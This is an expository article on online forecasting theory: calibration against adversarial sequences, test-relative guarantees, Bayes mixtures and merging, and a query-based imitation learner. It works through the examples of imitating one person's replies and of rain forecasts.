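# Online calibration and outcome indistinguishability on adversarial sequences, and what they can guarantee for imitators of human behavior

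## Forecasters, adversaries and tests

Online forecasting is the part of statistics and learning theory that studies forecasters who state probabilities one event at a time and see the outcome after each, as a weather service does when it gives a chance of rain every evening. Most statistical theory assumes that the data come from a fixed random source and asks how well a method does on average over that source. Online forecasting theory allows the outcomes to come from anywhere, even from an adversary who wants the forecaster to fail. For some forecasting rules, one can still prove that forecasts and outcomes will agree in specified ways. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, trace this form of the problem to work by Foster and Vohra in 1998.

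Such guarantees may also be useful for programs that imitate people. For example, a forecaster could follow the correspondence of one person, Vera, and assign a probability to every message she might send next. It could also write in her place by drawing a message at random according to those probabilities. A forecaster used this way is an imitator, and the quality of its imitation is limited by the quality of its forecasts.

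Programs of roughly this kind exist. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small language model to write a particular user's next message in AI assistant chats and Reddit threads, given a handful of that user's earlier messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes "user language models", which play the human side of a conversation with an assistant. Developers want such programs mainly to stand in for people when training or evaluating assistants.

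### One round

Each round has three steps. The program first receives a context $x_t$, made up of the conversation so far, the message Vera is about to answer, and perhaps the hour. It then outputs a forecast $p_t$. Finally, Vera writes a message, which is the outcome $y_t$. Farina and Perdomo (2026) set up language modelling this way in *Defensive Generation*. Their context is the whole history of tokens (words and word fragments), the forecast is a probability distribution over a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, and the outcome is the next token.

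A smaller case is enough for the arithmetic. In it, Vera's friends send her invitations, and she answers only "yes" (outcome 1) or "no" (outcome 0). The forecast is then a single number, the probability that she says yes.

Chance can enter in two places that are easy to confuse. The forecast is itself a probability, and the forecaster may also toss a private coin to decide which forecast to state. In an illustration from *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018), the forecaster announces 30% on heads and 60% on tails. A forecaster's rule is the procedure that turns the history, the context and any private coin tosses into a forecast.

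### What the adversary may know

In this theory, whoever picks the outcomes is called the adversary. Vera can be the adversary without wishing the program any harm. The term means only that the guarantee would hold even if she did.

An oblivious adversary fixes the entire sequence of outcomes before the first round. It may know the forecaster's full rule, but not how the forecaster's private coins will land. Ji and Gu's oblivious adversary, for example, takes the rule as input, plays the whole game in advance against the rule's average forecast, and records the outcomes. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) equivalently describes an oblivious adversary as a joint probability distribution over whole outcome sequences. The outcomes may therefore be random and may depend on one another in any way, provided they do not depend on the forecasts. If Vera never sees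 the program's predictions, she is oblivious in this sense, however erratic she is.

An adaptive adversary chooses each outcome after seeing all past forecasts and outcomes, but not the current forecast. Vera becomes adaptive once the program shows her, after each reply, what it had forecast for that reply. She may notice that it predicts she will refuse, and start accepting.

A forecaster is calibrated if a yes comes on about 30% of the rounds with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other value. No forecaster can be calibrated against Vera if she also sees the current forecast before she answers. Foster and Hart call such forecasts leaky. Vera can say yes whenever the forecast is below 50% and no otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Randomizing the forecast doesn't help, because she sees the result before she answers.

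These distinctions disappear for a rule that uses no private randomness. Anyone who has the rule and the history can compute the current forecast, so a deterministic forecaster always leaks it. Determinism is also useful, because any guarantee a deterministic learner has against oblivious adversaries also holds against adaptive ones, as *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) points out. Some weaker forms of agreement survive leaks, and Foster and Hart prove this for a version of calibration that pools nearby forecasts.

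Adaptivity also changes what a guarantee means, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They study regret, the difference between a player's total loss and the loss of the best fixed action on the same rounds. They describe an adversary who assigns a loss of 0 in the first round and then, if the player's first action was a certain $y$, a loss of 1 in every later round whatever the player does. A player who started with $y$ has no regret, because no other action would have had a lower loss on the rounds as they came. Yet starting with any other action would have led to a total loss of 0. In Vera's case, a guarantee about the messages she sent while the program was showing her its predictions does not cover what she would have written if it had shown her something else, or nothing.

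### Log loss, KL divergence and total variation distance

Log loss scores a forecast as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 for heads has a log loss of 0.105 if the coin lands heads and 2.303 if it lands tails. If a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens, its log loss is infinite. Anyone with a record of the forecasts and outcomes can compute log loss.

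KL divergence compares two distributions, the true one $q$ and the forecast $p$:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Suppose the coin is fair and the forecast for heads is still 0.9. The expected log loss is the average of 0.105 and 2.303, or 1.204. A forecast of 0.5 would have an expected log loss of 0.693. The difference, 0.511, is the KL divergence, which is the extra expected log loss from forecasting $p$ when the truth is $q$. Swapping the two probabilities changes the divergence. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the forecast is 0.5, it is 0.368.

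Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same event. For the fair coin and the forecast of 0.9, it is 0.4. If a sample is equally likely to come from either of two distributions, the best guess at its source is right with probability one half plus half the distance. *Graph Streaming Lower Bounds for Parameter Estimation and Property Testing* (2021) also uses this standard fact. Here the probability is 0.7, achieved by guessing the biased coin on heads and the fair one on tails.

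The two measures can differ greatly on rare events. Suppose one in a thousand of Vera's messages is an outburst, and the program gives outbursts probability zero but matches the distribution of her other messages exactly. The total variation distance is then 0.001, but the KL divergence is infinite. A small KL divergence $D$ does imply a small total variation distance, which is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality.

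Both measures require $q$, but Vera answers any exact context only once, so we can't estimate $q$ from repeated trials as we could a coin's bias. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make the general point that we see only outcomes, not the true probabilities they are drawn from. A measured loss doesn't reveal how far off the forecasts were either. A perfect forecaster of a fair coin gets an average log loss of 0.693, but so does a forecaster who says 0.5 every time while the outcomes strictly alternate and could have been predicted exactly.

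### Tests

There is another way to check forecasts, and it never mentions $q$. A test, or distinguisher, is a function $f(x,p,y)$ that takes the context, the forecast and an outcome and returns a number; *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls that number a score. One averages $f$ over the outcomes that occurred, then averages it again over simulated outcomes $\tilde y_t$ drawn from the forecasts, and compares:

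$$\text{gap}(f)=\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f(x_t,p_t,y_t)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y_t\sim p_t}\,f(x_t,p_t,\tilde y_t)\right|.$$

Here are five rounds with Vera. The test returns 1 if the invitation was for an evening and the reply was yes, and 0 otherwise.

| Round | Invitation | Forecast of yes | Vera's reply | Test on real reply | Expected test on simulated reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
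| 1 | evening | 0.7 | no (0) | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | daytime | 0.5 | yes (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | evening | 0.8 | no (0) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | daytime | 0.4 | yes (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | daytime | 0.6 | yes (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |

A cruder test that only counts yeses averages 0.6 on both the real and the simulated replies, so it shows no gap. The evening test has a gap of 0.30, because only the simulated Vera goes out at night. A test may also use the forecast. For example, a test that counts a yes only when the forecast was 0.6 or higher averages 0.2 on the real replies and 0.42 on the simulated ones.

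With yes-or-no outcomes the gap simplifies. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, show that, before one takes the absolute value, it equals the average of

$$\big[f(x_t,p_t,1)-f(x_t,p_t,0)\big]\,(y_t-p_t).$$

A test therefore weights the forecast errors $y_t-p_t$. The evening test puts weight 1 on evenings and 0 on the rest, so the weighted errors average $(-0.7-0.8)/5=-0.30$, as before.

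Five rounds prove little. If 0.7 and 0.8 had been Vera's true probabilities, she would still have refused on both evenings 6% of the time. More generally, Farina and Perdomo observe that if the outcomes were drawn from the forecast probabilities, chance alone would leave a summed difference of about $\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. That is about $1/\sqrt T$ per round, or 0.01 after ten thousand messages. Even forecasting the true probabilities would leave a difference of this size, so it would be odd to hold a forecaster to a much stricter standard.

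The absolute value in the definition matters because a model can also be distinguished when judges pick its replies too often. Wang and colleagues had people read a user's history and pick the real reply out of two. On chat data, participants chose the model's reply 57% of the time, give or take 5 points. Perfect imitation would give 50%, and a judge who reversed every choice would be right 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues capped the training reward to discourage replies that look more human than human ones.

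A single test is seldom of much interest, so guarantees bound the largest gap over a test class, a set $\mathcal F$ of tests that can be infinite. In Farina and Perdomo's language example, a fixed network turns the context into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, and the class contains every test that scores each possible next token by a linear function of that list. The bound must depend on the size of the coefficients, since doubling a test doubles its gap. If $\Phi(x)$ contains no information about the hour, the evening test is not in the class, and the program could pass every test in the class while having Vera go out every night.

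### Two promises, and two meanings of "usually"

There are two competing standards for what an imitator should guarantee. Distributional matching guarantees that the program's distribution over messages is close to Vera's, in KL divergence or total variation distance. A test-relative guarantee means that no test in a stated class has a gap above a stated error.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. An imitator within 0.01 of Vera would therefore match the probability of every possible property of her messages to within 0.01, including properties nobody had thought to check. Theoretical work usually achieves such closeness with Bayes mixtures, which are weighted averages of many candidate predictors. The test-relative guarantee covers only the listed tests, and only as an average over rounds, but it does not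 require Vera to have a distribution. Farina and Perdomo say explicitly that their guarantee is not closeness in statistical distance, and that with arbitrary data there is no underlying distribution to be close to.

A guarantee relative to a class of tests can come in two strengths. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) fixes a distribution, called Nature's, from which both the cases and their outcomes are drawn. A predictor meets the definition if each test in the class accepts real and simulated outcomes with nearly equal probability over that distribution. Like other familiar machine-learning guarantees, this one holds on average over data like the training data. If Vera changes jobs, or her friends start inviting her to different things, the new messages no longer come from that distribution and the guarantee no longer applies.

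"On every sequence" means that the bound holds for any contexts and outcomes, and that the only randomness is in the forecaster's own choices. In a simple example from Perdomo and Recht, the forecaster forecasts 0 in the first round and from then on forecasts that Vera will repeat her previous answer. The forecasts add up to $y_1+\dots+y_{T-1}$ and the outcomes to $y_1+\dots+y_T$, so the two averages differ by at most $1/T$ on any sequence. If Vera alternates, beginning with a yes, this forecaster is wrong in every round but still passes the yes-counting test.

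The rule works only because it receives each real reply before making the next forecast. If the program were frozen to forecast 0.6 for every evening invitation and Vera always stayed in, its error would be 0.6 on every such evening. An imitator that stops updating when its training ends can have a guarantee of the average kind at best. The stronger kind requires a forecaster that keeps receiving the person's real answers. Even then, it bounds only an average over the whole run, so bad forecasts one week can cancel opposite errors in another.

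## What matching a person's whole distribution requires

Distributional matching would be very useful if a developer could achieve it. Suppose the KL divergence from Vera's distribution over her next message to the program's is 0.02 nats (units of log loss with natural logarithms). By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1$, so the probability of any event, such as giving away a friend's secret, differs by at most 0.1 between Vera and the program.

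The cap only weakly limits errors on rare events. If one in a thousand of Vera's messages is an outburst, a program within 0.02 nats of her could produce outbursts about 24 times as often as she does.

Events can also concern a whole conversation. The KL divergence between two distributions over a text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, a rule that Cao and Vempala (2025) use in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* to relate divergence to tests. A message of 200 tokens stays within 0.02 nats only if the program is off by no more than 0.0001 nats per token on average. At that accuracy, a correspondence of 100,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality then caps the difference in any event's probability at 2.2, which is no restriction, since probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

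The guarantee is stronger for tests that look only a short way ahead. Suppose a test reads the next $k$ tokens after what the person really wrote, and averages its result over all $n$ positions. Cao and Vempala bound its gap by $\sqrt{kD/2n}$, where $D$ is the divergence of the whole text. For ten-token stretches of the long correspondence, the bound is 0.022.

### Mixing many candidate predictors

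A Bayes mixture starts from a list of candidate predictors $\nu_i$, each of which gives a probability to every possible sequence of replies, and from positive weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The mixture gives a sequence the probability

$$\xi(y_{1:T})=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(y_{1:T}).$$

In each round, its forecast is the weighted average of the components' forecasts. After the reply, it multiplies each component's weight by the probability that component gave to the reply, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two components start with equal weights, and one always forecasts a yes with probability 0.8 while the other always forecasts it with probability 0.3. The first forecast is 0.55. If Vera accepts, the weight of the 0.8 component rises to 0.73 and the next forecast rises to 0.66.

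The guarantee follows from the fact that a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so $\xi(y_{1:T})\ge w_i\,\nu_i(y_{1:T})$. A forecaster's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence, because the probabilities of successive replies multiply. Taking logarithms therefore gives

$$\text{loss}(\xi)\;\le\;\text{loss}(\nu_i)+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}\qquad\text{for every component } i.$$

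The argument makes no assumption about where the replies come from, so the bound holds on every sequence. With 1,000 equally weighted components, the total extra loss is at most $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, regardless of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 messages, that is at most 0.0007 nats per message. With a million components, the bound on the total is still only 13.8 nats.

If one of the thousand components is exactly right about Vera, the bound on the mixture's extra log loss already guarantees distributional matching. KL divergence is expected extra log loss, so the expected divergences sum to at most 6.9 nats over all rounds. The expected number of rounds in which the mixture is more than 0.02 nats away from her distribution is therefore at most 345, however long it runs.

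If every component is wrong, however, more data may not bring the mixture close to the person's distribution. Suppose Vera accepts 90% of daytime invitations and 10% of evening ones, and half of her invitations are for the evening. The thousand components ignore the hour, and each forecasts a fixed probability, from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001. The best component forecasts 0.5, and the mixture settles near that forecast. The mixture's total loss always stays within 6.9 nats of the best component's. But a forecast of 0.5 is 0.368 nats from Vera's true probability, which adds up to about 3,700 nats over 10,000 invitations, and the total variation distance stays at about 0.4 in every round.

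Averaging the bound over Vera's distribution shows that, for every component $i$, the mixture's total divergence from her is at most that component's total divergence plus $\ln(1/w_i)$. This guarantee would be useful to a developer who knew that some component was close to her, but the bound gives no way to find out whether any component is.

### When forecasts merge with the truth

A theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962 promises something stronger than good forecasts of the next message. Let $P$ be the true distribution over infinite sequences of replies and $Q$ the forecaster's. $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$ if every event that has probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$. When this condition holds, then with $P$-probability 1,

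$$\sup_A\big|P(A\mid y_{1:t})-Q(A\mid y_{1:t})\big|\to 0,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events in the future, however distant. This is called merging. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents it as a result about two people with different prior beliefs. If they agree on which events are impossible, they will eventually give similar probabilities to everything that might still happen.

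A mixture that contains the truth meets the condition, because it gives every event at least $w_i$ times the true probability. A forecaster can also meet the condition when some of its probabilities are wrong. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a source produces ones with probability 2/3 until its first zero and behaves like a fair coin after that. A forecaster who treats it as a fair coin throughout still merges with the truth, because the first zero is certain to occur and the forecasts are correct from then on.

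A neural network gives positive probability to every token, and hence to every finite text, but this doesn't guarantee that it satisfies the condition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows why with two biased coins. One lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, so both give positive probability to every finite sequence. But the long-run share of heads is at most one half with probability 0 for the first coin and 1 for the second. A forecaster who always uses the wrong coin's probabilities is off by 1/3 on every flip.

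*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) states that merging happens only if absolute continuity holds, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that it is "essentially a necessary condition". Even when it holds, the theorem guarantees merging only in the limit and doesn't establish how many messages a developer needs.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) calls the condition restrictive and instead proves a version about betting. A gambler who bets against two forecasters can discredit at least one of them unless their predictions converge. If one forecaster were Vera's true distribution and the other were the program, the program would have to merge with her distribution or lose money. But the gambler would need to see Vera's probabilities as well as the program's, and nobody can see Vera's.

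### An imitator that asks for help

So far the forecaster has seen every reply. A program that writes in Vera's place doesn't see them all, because she writes no reply when the program acts for her. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator designed for this situation. It can hand any decision back to the person it imitates, called the demonstrator, and it learns only from the decisions she makes.

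The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of policies, each with a positive prior weight. A policy gives probabilities for the demonstrator's next action after any history. Cohen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list. In each round, the imitator ranks the policies by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

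Suppose two policies remain for Vera, one with a probability of 0.7 for yes and the other 0.6. The imitator answers yes with probability 0.6 and no with probability 0.3, and asks Vera with probability 0.1. If 0.7 is correct, the total probability of a no is $0.3+0.1\times0.3=0.33$, which is 1.1 times Vera's own 0.3. In general, as long as the true policy is among those kept, the probability of any action is at most (1 + the query probability) times its probability under Vera's own policy.

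Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy is kept in every round with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. For $w=1/1000$ and $\alpha=1/100{,}000$, that is 99%. They also bound the number

$$s=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, as a ceiling on the expected sum of the cubes of all query probabilities. Since the sum is finite, queries become rarer and rarer, though they may never stop altogether.

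The KL bound follows from this because, while the true policy is kept, the divergence in any round is at most the query probability. With only the sum of their cubes bounded, the query probabilities can add up to a total that grows as $t^{2/3}$ over $t$ rounds, so the bound on total divergence grows at the same rate. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies the bound by 100 and divides the average per round by 10. A mixture that saw all of Vera's replies would have a fixed limit of $\ln(1/w)$ on its total divergence. The imitator's guarantee is weaker because it sees her replies only when it queries her. The result also requires Vera's friends to react to a message in the same way whether she or the program wrote it.

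The divergence here has the imitator's distribution first, which is the reverse of the order used for the mixture. It becomes infinite if the imitator does something that Vera would never do, while leaving out something she would do costs much less. Cohen and colleagues' last theorem is about such unwanted events. If an event has probability $b$ over $t$ rounds when Vera makes all the decisions, then the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy stays among those kept is at most

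$$\frac{t^2 s}{\Big(\ln\frac{t^2 s}{27\,b}-3\ln\ln\big(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,b^{1/3}}\big)\Big)^3}.$$

The bound goes to zero as $b$ does, but extremely slowly, because it depends on $b$ only through a logarithm. With two actions, a thousand rounds and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, the bound is below 1 only if $b$ is below about $10^{-158{,}000{,}000}$. Even if the true policy starts with half of all the weight and $\alpha$ is 0.005, $b$ has to be below about $10^{-43{,}000}$. So the theorem proves that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but it can't certify a real system against any event that people worry about.

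The method may perform much better than its bounds guarantee. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million policies, including the true one. A client quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which involved a request, the imitator queried the employee about 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. The imitator was very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the policies still under consideration gave one choice for the second client probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11.

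### People outside the class

In the simulation, the employee was one of the half million policies. Cohen and colleagues count the assumption that the demonstrator is among the candidate policies as one of the main weaknesses of their results, and they expect any computational model to differ somewhat from the real demonstrator. They also have no general advice on choosing $\alpha$, which should be well below a prior weight that the developer doesn't know.

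For a neural network, the corresponding class is everything that some setting of its weights can compute. Vera's messages depend on how she slept and what a colleague told her at lunch, neither of which is in the context. There may still be a distribution over what she writes given the context, but there is no reason to expect that the network can represent it exactly. Ordinary training also searches for a single good setting instead of averaging over all of them, so even the mixture's bound relative to its best component doesn't automatically carry over.

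One could try to include Vera by making the list enormous. Cohen and colleagues suggest listing all programs that compute a policy, with prior weights that halve for each additional bit of program length. The full mixture, known as Solomonoff's prior, is incomputable, but their imitator becomes computable if the list contains only programs that run in linear time. The bound grows with program length, since a program of $L$ bits has a $\ln(1/w)$ of about $0.69L$. If the shortest program that behaves like Vera had a billion bits, the limit on the mixture's total divergence would be about 690 million nats. She would have to send about 35 billion messages before the bound guaranteed an average divergence of at most 0.02 nats per message.

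### Text that is hard to write in order

Some distributions are easy to sample as a whole but hard to sample one token at a time. Cao and Vempala's example is a text of the form "The prime factors of $m$ are $p_1\times p_2$", where the two factors are large random primes. A person can write such a text by picking the primes first and multiplying them to get $m$. A language model has to write $m$ first and then work out its factors from the text so far. If it could do that reliably, it could also factor any $m$ that someone else put into the prompt.

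Cao and Vempala assume, as is standard in cryptography, that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor the product of two large enough random primes more than 1% of the time. This implies that, for large enough numbers, the output of any polynomial-time model that works token by token has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the true distribution. The maximum distance is 1, so such a model fails almost completely to match the distribution.

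People do something similar whenever they start from the answer. Vera may think of a word, make up a riddle for it and reveal the word two messages later. A program could imitate this by choosing the word in hidden notes before it writes the riddle. But if Vera wrote the riddle and the program takes over before the answer, the program has to solve the riddle, while Vera only has to remember the word. Most of her messages aren't like this, so the example rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that a typical message is too hard to imitate.

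A test-relative guarantee doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Cao and Vempala's main theorem, which covers tests of bounded size, accommodates this problem by letting the network's running time become exponentially long.

### Checking closeness

If a developer had an imitator that matched Vera closely, they couldn't tell from its log loss. As Cao and Vempala write out, the expected loss is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution (a perfect forecaster's loss), and the developer doesn't know that entropy.

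The alternative is to compare samples. The standard benchmark is to decide whether a distribution over $N$ possibilities is uniform or at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from uniform. If all samples come from the same distribution, this takes on the order of $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$ of them, as Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) report in *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples*. The $\sqrt N$ comes from the need for repeated samples, as in the birthday problem. When all $N$ possibilities are equally likely, the first repeat tends to come after about $\sqrt N$ samples. If half of them never occur, repeats come somewhat sooner. Until there are repeats, a tester who doesn't know which half might be missing can't tell the two cases apart, because both produce a list of different items.

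For strings of 100 bits, $N$ is $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, and its square root is about $1.1\times10^{15}$. Collecting that many samples at one per second would take 36 million years. Yet a 100-bit message can be as short as seven words picked freely from a list of 20,000. Uniform distributions are the hardest case, and checking the program's forecast takes far fewer samples if it puts nearly all its probability on a handful of replies. When many different replies are plausible, as they are in ordinary conversation, checking takes too many samples to be practical.

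Those samples would also all have to be answers to the same context, which Vera answers only once. Garg and colleagues studied the case where each sample comes from a different distribution and the goal is only to test whether the average of these distributions is uniform. Even $N/2$ samples aren't enough to tell a uniform average from one at a distance of 1/4 from uniform. For 100-bit strings, $N/2$ is more than $10^{29}$.

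Their construction works even with four possible replies and two contexts. In one world, Vera always gives reply A in the first context and reply C in the second. In the other, she tosses a coin between A and B in the first context and between C and D in the second. Either way, an observer sees two different replies, one from each context, and can't tell the worlds apart without knowing beforehand which replies belong together. A second sample from each context would help, because in the first world the two samples from a context would always match. Garg and colleagues show that with two samples per distribution, the number of samples needed falls back to about $\sqrt N$ for a fixed accuracy. *Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples* (2019) describes the same difficulty, that completely different collections of distributions can lead to identical samples.

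One way around this is to assume that Vera behaves similarly in similar contexts and pool the samples from them. Garg and colleagues note that the ordinary methods work if all the distributions are close enough to their average. But the check then depends on an assumption about Vera that the samples can't confirm. Checking a single event chosen in advance is much easier, because the accuracy depends on how many messages she sent, not on how many different ones she could have written.

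## Calibration on every sequence

One can check calibration, like the other tests, from a record of forecasts and outcomes alone. The idea comes from weather forecasting. As Qiao and Valiant (2020) recount in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, Brier suggested in 1950 comparing the stated chance of rain with the share of days on which it rained. A forecaster can guarantee calibration even against an adversary, but only if it randomizes its forecasts or the measure of calibration pools nearly equal forecasts.

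### Calibration error

Let $n(p)$ be the number of rounds in which the forecaster stated the probability $p$, and $m(p)$ the number of those rounds in which the outcome was 1. If the forecasts of $p$ were right on average, $m(p)$ would equal $p\,n(p)$. The calibration error adds up the gaps:

$$\text{Cal}_T=\sum_p\big|\,m(p)-p\,n(p)\,\big|.$$

Here is a ten-day rain record, sorted by forecast:

| Forecast | Days with this forecast | Rainy days implied | Rainy days observed | Gap |
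|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Total | 10 | 4.4 | 4 | 2.4 |

The calibration error is 2.4, or 0.24 per day. Comparing only the total number of rainy days with the sum of the forecasts would give a gap of 0.4, because the excess of rain at 50% would cancel most of the shortfall at 80%. Calibration error is the largest total you can get by multiplying each forecast error $y_t-p_t$ by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends only on the forecast, then adding the results. In the rain record, the best weights are 1 at 50% and −1 at 80%, so the two gaps add instead of cancelling. Multicalibration also lets the weights depend on the context.

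A forecaster who said 40% on all ten days would have had a calibration error of zero without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Calibration is therefore a minimum requirement. The theory is about whether a forecaster can make the error grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that the average error per round goes to zero.

### What a Bayesian expects

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all sequences of outcomes. Each forecast is the probability of the next outcome given the outcomes so far. The mixtures of candidate predictors in the previous section work this way. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that such a forecaster expects to be well calibrated. Oakes (1985) explains that this means the forecaster's prior assigns probability one to calibration.

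The reason is that, under the prior, each error $y_t-p_t$ has mean zero given the past. The errors on days with a 30% forecast are then like the winnings in a fair game, and their average goes to zero as such days accumulate.

This is no protection against an adversary, because nothing forces the outcomes to follow the prior. Laplace's rule is a simple example. After $k$ rainy days out of $n$, it forecasts rain with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A Bayesian makes these forecasts if they think of the weather as tosses of one coin whose bias could equally well be any number from 0 to 1. Suppose that rainy and dry days alternate, beginning with a rainy one. The forecasts are then

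$$\tfrac12,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac35,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac47,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac59,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac6{11},\ \dots$$

It rains after every forecast of exactly one half and stays dry after every other forecast. The calibration error is 5.4 after ten days and just over 500,000 after a million days. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the prior assigns probability zero to a sequence that alternates forever between rainy and dry days.

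### Why deterministic forecasters fail

The alternating weather follows a simple rule, which is to let it rain whenever the forecast is at most one half. This is how Vera could defeat leaky forecasts, and a deterministic forecaster always leaks. The adversary chooses

$$y_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_t\le \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } p_t>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

When the forecast value $p$ is at most $\frac12$, every outcome after that forecast was 1, so the gap is $n(p)(1-p) \ge n(p)/2$. When $p$ is above $\frac12$, every outcome was 0, so the gap is $n(p)\,p > n(p)/2$. The $n(p)$ add up to $T$, so the calibration error is at least $T/2$.

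Ji and Gu credit this impossibility to Oakes's 1985 paper and to a comment by Dawid published alongside it. Oakes stated that no prior is "self-calibrating", meaning calibrated whatever happens. The impossibility holds even if the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it fixes the whole sequence in advance.

A neural network that computes next-token probabilities from the text so far is normally deterministic in this sense. Drawing the reply at random doesn't help, because the forecast is already fixed by then. For every such network, there is a sequence of yes-or-no answers on which its calibration error is at least half the number of answers. Vera is unlikely to produce that sequence by accident, but a guarantee for every sequence has to cover it.

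### Tossing a coin between two forecasts

The adversary's rule stops working if the adversary has to choose the outcome before the forecaster's private coin lands. Qiao and Valiant give an example of how the forecaster can use this. Suppose it has rained on two fewer of the days with a 40% forecast than the forecasts implied, and on two more of the days with a 60% forecast. The forecaster now tosses a fair coin to decide between 40% and 60%.

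If it rains, a forecast of 40% reduces the calibration error by 0.6 and a forecast of 60% increases it by 0.4. If it stays dry, the forecast of 60% reduces the error by 0.6 and the forecast of 40% increases it by 0.4. The error therefore falls by 0.1 on average whether or not it rains, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how likely rain is.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can keep the average calibration error per round close to zero on every sequence, even against an adaptive adversary. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that they had a technical report on the result by 1991, but that many journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

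### Hart's proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995. It treats forecasting as a game of $T$ rounds in which the forecaster may only use the $N$ values

$$\frac1{2N},\ \frac3{2N},\ \dots,\ \frac{2N-1}{2N}.$$

With $N=10$, the values are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Every probability is within $1/(2N)$ of one of them. Both players may randomize, and both see all past forecasts and outcomes. There are finitely many rounds, forecasts and outcomes, so each player has finitely many deterministic strategies.

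Hart then swaps the order of play using von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which applies to finite games whose players may randomize. If a player has a good enough reply to each strategy of the opponent, the theorem guarantees that the player also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who knows how the opponent randomizes can always break even on average. The theorem therefore guarantees a single strategy that breaks even on average against every opponent, and choosing each move with probability one third is such a strategy. Hart therefore only has to find a good reply for a forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy.

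Such a forecaster can work out the true probability $q_t$ that the next outcome will be 1, given everything that has happened so far. It states the nearest of the $N$ values. Its calibration error comes from rounding and chance.

Rounding moves each forecast by at most $1/(2N)$, so over $T$ rounds it contributes at most $T/(2N)$.

To bound the contribution of chance, take one forecast value $p$ and add up $y_t-q_t$ over the rounds in which the forecaster stated it. Each term has a mean of zero given the past and a variance of at most 1/4, and terms from different rounds are uncorrelated. After $n(p)$ such rounds, the sum typically has a size of at most $\frac12\sqrt{n(p)}$. The total over all $N$ values is largest when the forecaster uses each value equally often, which is $T/N$ times. It is then

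$$N\cdot\frac12\sqrt{\frac TN}=\frac12\sqrt{NT}.$$

Together, the two contributions give

$$\mathbb E[\text{Cal}_T]\;\le\;\frac{T}{2N}+\frac{\sqrt{NT}}2 .$$

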